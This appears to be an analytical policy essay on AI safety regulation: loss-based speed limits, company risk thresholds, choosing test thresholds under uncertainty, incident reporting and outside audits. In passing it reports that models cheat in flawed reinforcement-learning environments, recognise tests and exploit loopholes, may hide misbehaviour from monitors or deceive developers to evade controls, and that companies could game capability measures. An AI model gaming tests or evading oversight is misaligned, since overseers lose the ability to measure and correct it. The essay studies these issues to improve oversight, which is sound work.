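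An auditor would notice that, but a milder version would be less obvious. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain some rare symbol, and a company trains its model to give each of them a probability of one in a million. Each then adds 13.8 to the total loss, instead of perhaps 0.7, and the average loss rises by 0.13. A model with a true loss of 0.69, where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, would score 0.82 and look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan thinks this kind of evasion has almost no downside, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

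Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that might or might not count as cheating. A company could have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden words. It could also change its tokenizer. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

Differences between tokenizers can distort comparisons of loss even when every company is honest. Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the length of the text corrects for this. A loss of 0.80 per token with four characters per token and a loss of 0.60 with three both come to 0.20 per character.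 OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are not hard. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could surely raise its loss while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Manheim agreed that such deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate.

Kaplan's objection about side effects would apply even if nobody cheated. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more work into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models. Reinforcement learning uses environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards, and a model can learn to cheat if an environment rewards cheating. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and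 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow capability growth but increase the risk of misbehaviour. Kaplan works for one of the companies the limit would bind, but other developers would face the same incentive.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same loss, capability index scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would. Companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than these developers did, which would make the cap less effective. But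 the cap could be more effective for the leading companies because they have no stronger models to learn from, while open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models.

Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang" of unused algorithmic progress. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit prevented their company from fully using. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, a company's methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient after a six-month pause as they were at the start. If the limit ended or the company broke it, capabilities could jump. A spy could also steal the methods and use them at once. Other ways of slowing AI have similar effects. For example, a company that moves computers from research to other work can later move them back.

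Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway. They argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that the limit might last or end gradually. They think an auditor would probably notice serious cheating, and the companies could then amend the standard. A limit that ignores reinforcement learning is incomplete, but they think it is better than none unless it crowds out something better. They would also prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

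Some supporters of a limit on loss are convinced that AI development should slow down now. Their support depends very little on whether loss is a valid proxy for any particular risk, because almost any limit would suit them as long as it slows companies down. Someone who doesn't share that conviction would need to know what becomes dangerous at a loss of 0.70 that isn't dangerous at 0.76, and nobody can say.

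Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would accompany a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself.

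Kaplan's measures could be manipulated too. If a rule limited capability scores, a company could stay below the limit by testing its models less thoroughly. In the cyber range, allowing ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%, so testing with a modest token budget could hide a good deal of a model's ability.

### How companies define their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the published cyber thresholds of three leading companies. OpenAI defines its thresholds by capability. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model's help with major cyberattacks would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It still tests its models' hacking ability, but its policy does not commit it to adding safeguards when a test reaches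 any particular result.

Evaluators can test a capability threshold fairly directly, but the threshold doesn't account for how the company will release the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricting a highly capable model to vetted customers cuts its added harm about 200-fold, although its capability stays the same. Such a model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold and remain below Google DeepMind's. An expected-harm threshold is closer to what matters, but someone has to estimate the harm, possibly an employee of the company that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

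Deciding case by case lets a company consider all its evidence, including evidence that doesn't fit any threshold. But outsiders can't tell in advance which result would make the company act, or show afterwards that it should have acted.

Anthropic moved further towards case-by-case decisions on cyber risk when it revised its policy in February 2026. The previous version listed significant help with sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk, but postponed setting the threshold and the necessary safeguards because they were "not clear at present". According to Anterola and colleagues, the new version dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on what several developers do. That is a good reason for a company to hesitate before adopting a burdensome limit alone, but a weaker reason for having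 no threshold at all, since a threshold can also trigger simple measures, such as telling the government.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A threshold based on expectations gives people time to prepare. It also doesn't depend on the measured speed-up at Anthropic, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could report a lower one. Anthropic's statement is more credible than a denial would have been, although a company preparing to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that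 its progress is accelerating.

Most safety frameworks are vague about when a company will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining a way to measure severity. Many also made important steps such as pausing development optional, with phrases such as "may consider".

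Some companies measure the risk of a model relative to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues note that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. If five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 20% to the existing risk, each company can call its contribution modest, but the risk ends up about 2.5 times as high.

The law may also give developers a reason to be vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to pause at a specific score is much easier to break than a promise to consider pausing where appropriate.

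### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Waiting makes sense when a study that could change the decision will report soon, but less so when nobody is running one or the evidence is getting worse. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A regulator who waits two years may therefore have less informative tests than those available today.

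Governments can reduce the downsides of acting early by making rules easy to change. They can give a rule an expiry date, or fix the acceptable level of risk and let companies change how they meet it. Koessler and colleagues consider the flexibility of the second option an advantage of risk thresholds because it avoids locking in premature safety measures. Neither option works if the rule creates an industry or an agency that depends on keeping it.

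Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, prefer measures that would help whichever forecast is right. Fixing software flaws faster protects against human hackers as well as AI, and better detection of outbreaks helps with natural epidemics. Recording what AI agents do inside a company catches ordinary bugs as well as deliberate deception. Governments can begin these measures without a validated proxy. But the measures may be far from enough if the more alarming forecasts are right, and they don't provide a basis for deciding whether to release a particular model.

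### Choosing a threshold when errors are costly

A release decision needs a threshold, even if nobody is sure what a score means. Suppose a regulator tests every new model for a dangerous capability. Harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One model in ten is dangerous. Flagging a harmless model costs 1 unit, and missing a dangerous one costs L units. With a threshold of c, the expected cost per model is

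0.9 × P(harmless model scores above c) + 0.1 × L × P(dangerous model scores below c)

Raising the threshold reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where a small change in c would alter both by the same amount, which for these curves is at

c = 60 + 5 ln(9 / L)

| Cost of a missed danger (L) | Best threshold | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
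| 1 | 71.0 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 59.5 | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 48.0 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.4 | 91% | 0.04% |

Every row uses the same test, but the best threshold ranges from above the average dangerous model's score to well below the average harmless model's score. So two people can agree on what a score shows and still disagree about where to set the threshold, because they disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

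Each tenfold increase in L lowers the best threshold by 11.5 points. Doubt about the link between capability and harm raises it. If a regulator thinks there is only a one in ten chance that a missed model would lead to the expected harm, L is a tenth as large and the threshold should be 11.5 points higher. Incomplete validation therefore changes where the threshold should be, but doesn't make the test useless.

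If the regulator sets the threshold low to allow for error, it flags many harmless models, more than half of them at L = 100. If flags block releases, the public loses many useful products. Companies may also come to treat flags as a formality, and a small agency may not have enough staff to examine them all.

This is the argument for Koessler and colleagues' proposal to use a rough proxy only to trigger scrutiny. Suppose missing a danger does ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking a release, and wrongly ordering extra tests does a tenth as much harm as wrongly blocking. L is then 10 for blocking and 100 for extra tests. If those tests are good at finding danger, the regulator should order them for models that score above 48, and block a release only on stronger evidence. But if the tests can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, using the proxy this way only postpones the decision.

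Nuclear safety has a similar arrangement. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK, the risk of death for a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, regulators can ask for more evidence or more precautions instead of having to choose between approval and a ban.

Goodhart's law makes the regulator's errors more common. Suppose L is 10 and the developers of dangerous models learn to lower their scores by 10 points without making the models any safer. At a threshold of 59.5, the regulator now misses 48% of dangerous models instead of 15%. The best response is to lower the threshold to about 54. That still misses 27% of dangerous models, and it hurts honest developers because it raises the share of harmless models flagged to 35%.

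Combining proxies can reduce one kind of error, though it may increase another. Suppose two tests each miss 15% of dangerous models and flag 17% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A regulator who acts if either test raises an alarm will miss only about 2% of dangerous models but flag 31% of harmless ones. A regulator who acts only if both tests raise an alarm will flag 3% of harmless models but miss 28% of dangerous ones. Under the first rule, developers who want to cheat also have to manipulate two tests instead of one.

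The gain is smaller when the tests make the same errors, as two measures of general capability probably do. Kaplan's combination is better here because a test of whether a model can evade monitoring provides information that loss and a capability index don't. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

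### Incident reports and outside audits

The costs in such a calculation are guesses until someone records what models do after release. Reports required by two state laws will supply some of that information. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

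An incident report is most useful for validation if the regulator can match it with the model's test scores and how much the model is used. Analysts could then check whether models with higher scores have more incidents per million tasks, and whether the relation is the same for old and new models. Existing public databases don't allow this direct test of the proxy.

However, the reports would miss a lot. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that harm has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The UK test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project did no harm and began as an evaluation, so it would probably not have counted. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below SB 53's compute threshold, so a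 developer may not have to report an incident involving a similar model. Developers also can't report incidents they can't observe, such as a crime someone committed with downloaded weights.

Serious incidents will probably be rare as well. If developers report five in a year, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a year. With such counts, analysts could detect a tenfold rise between model generations, but not a 50% rise.

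Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one company has ten incidents and detects eight, while another has twenty and detects four. The second company would report half as many incidents despite having twice as many. A regulator who punished companies for high counts would discourage them from looking for incidents.

Outside auditors could correct for this by measuring how much a company's monitoring misses. They could stage 100 harmless imitation incidents and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 40, a company that recorded 12 real incidents probably had about 30. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the staged incidents resemble real ones, since a model that hides its misbehaviour carefully would be harder to catch.

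Auditors can also see near misses, unreleased models and internal use, which the reporting laws may not cover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

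The public may still not see the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions. For example, Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment, although it let METR publish a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A regulator with the power to read the full version could use it to test proxies without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

Auditors who depend on a company's permission also risk losing access if they are too critical. Few companies have strong internal checks to make up for this. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.
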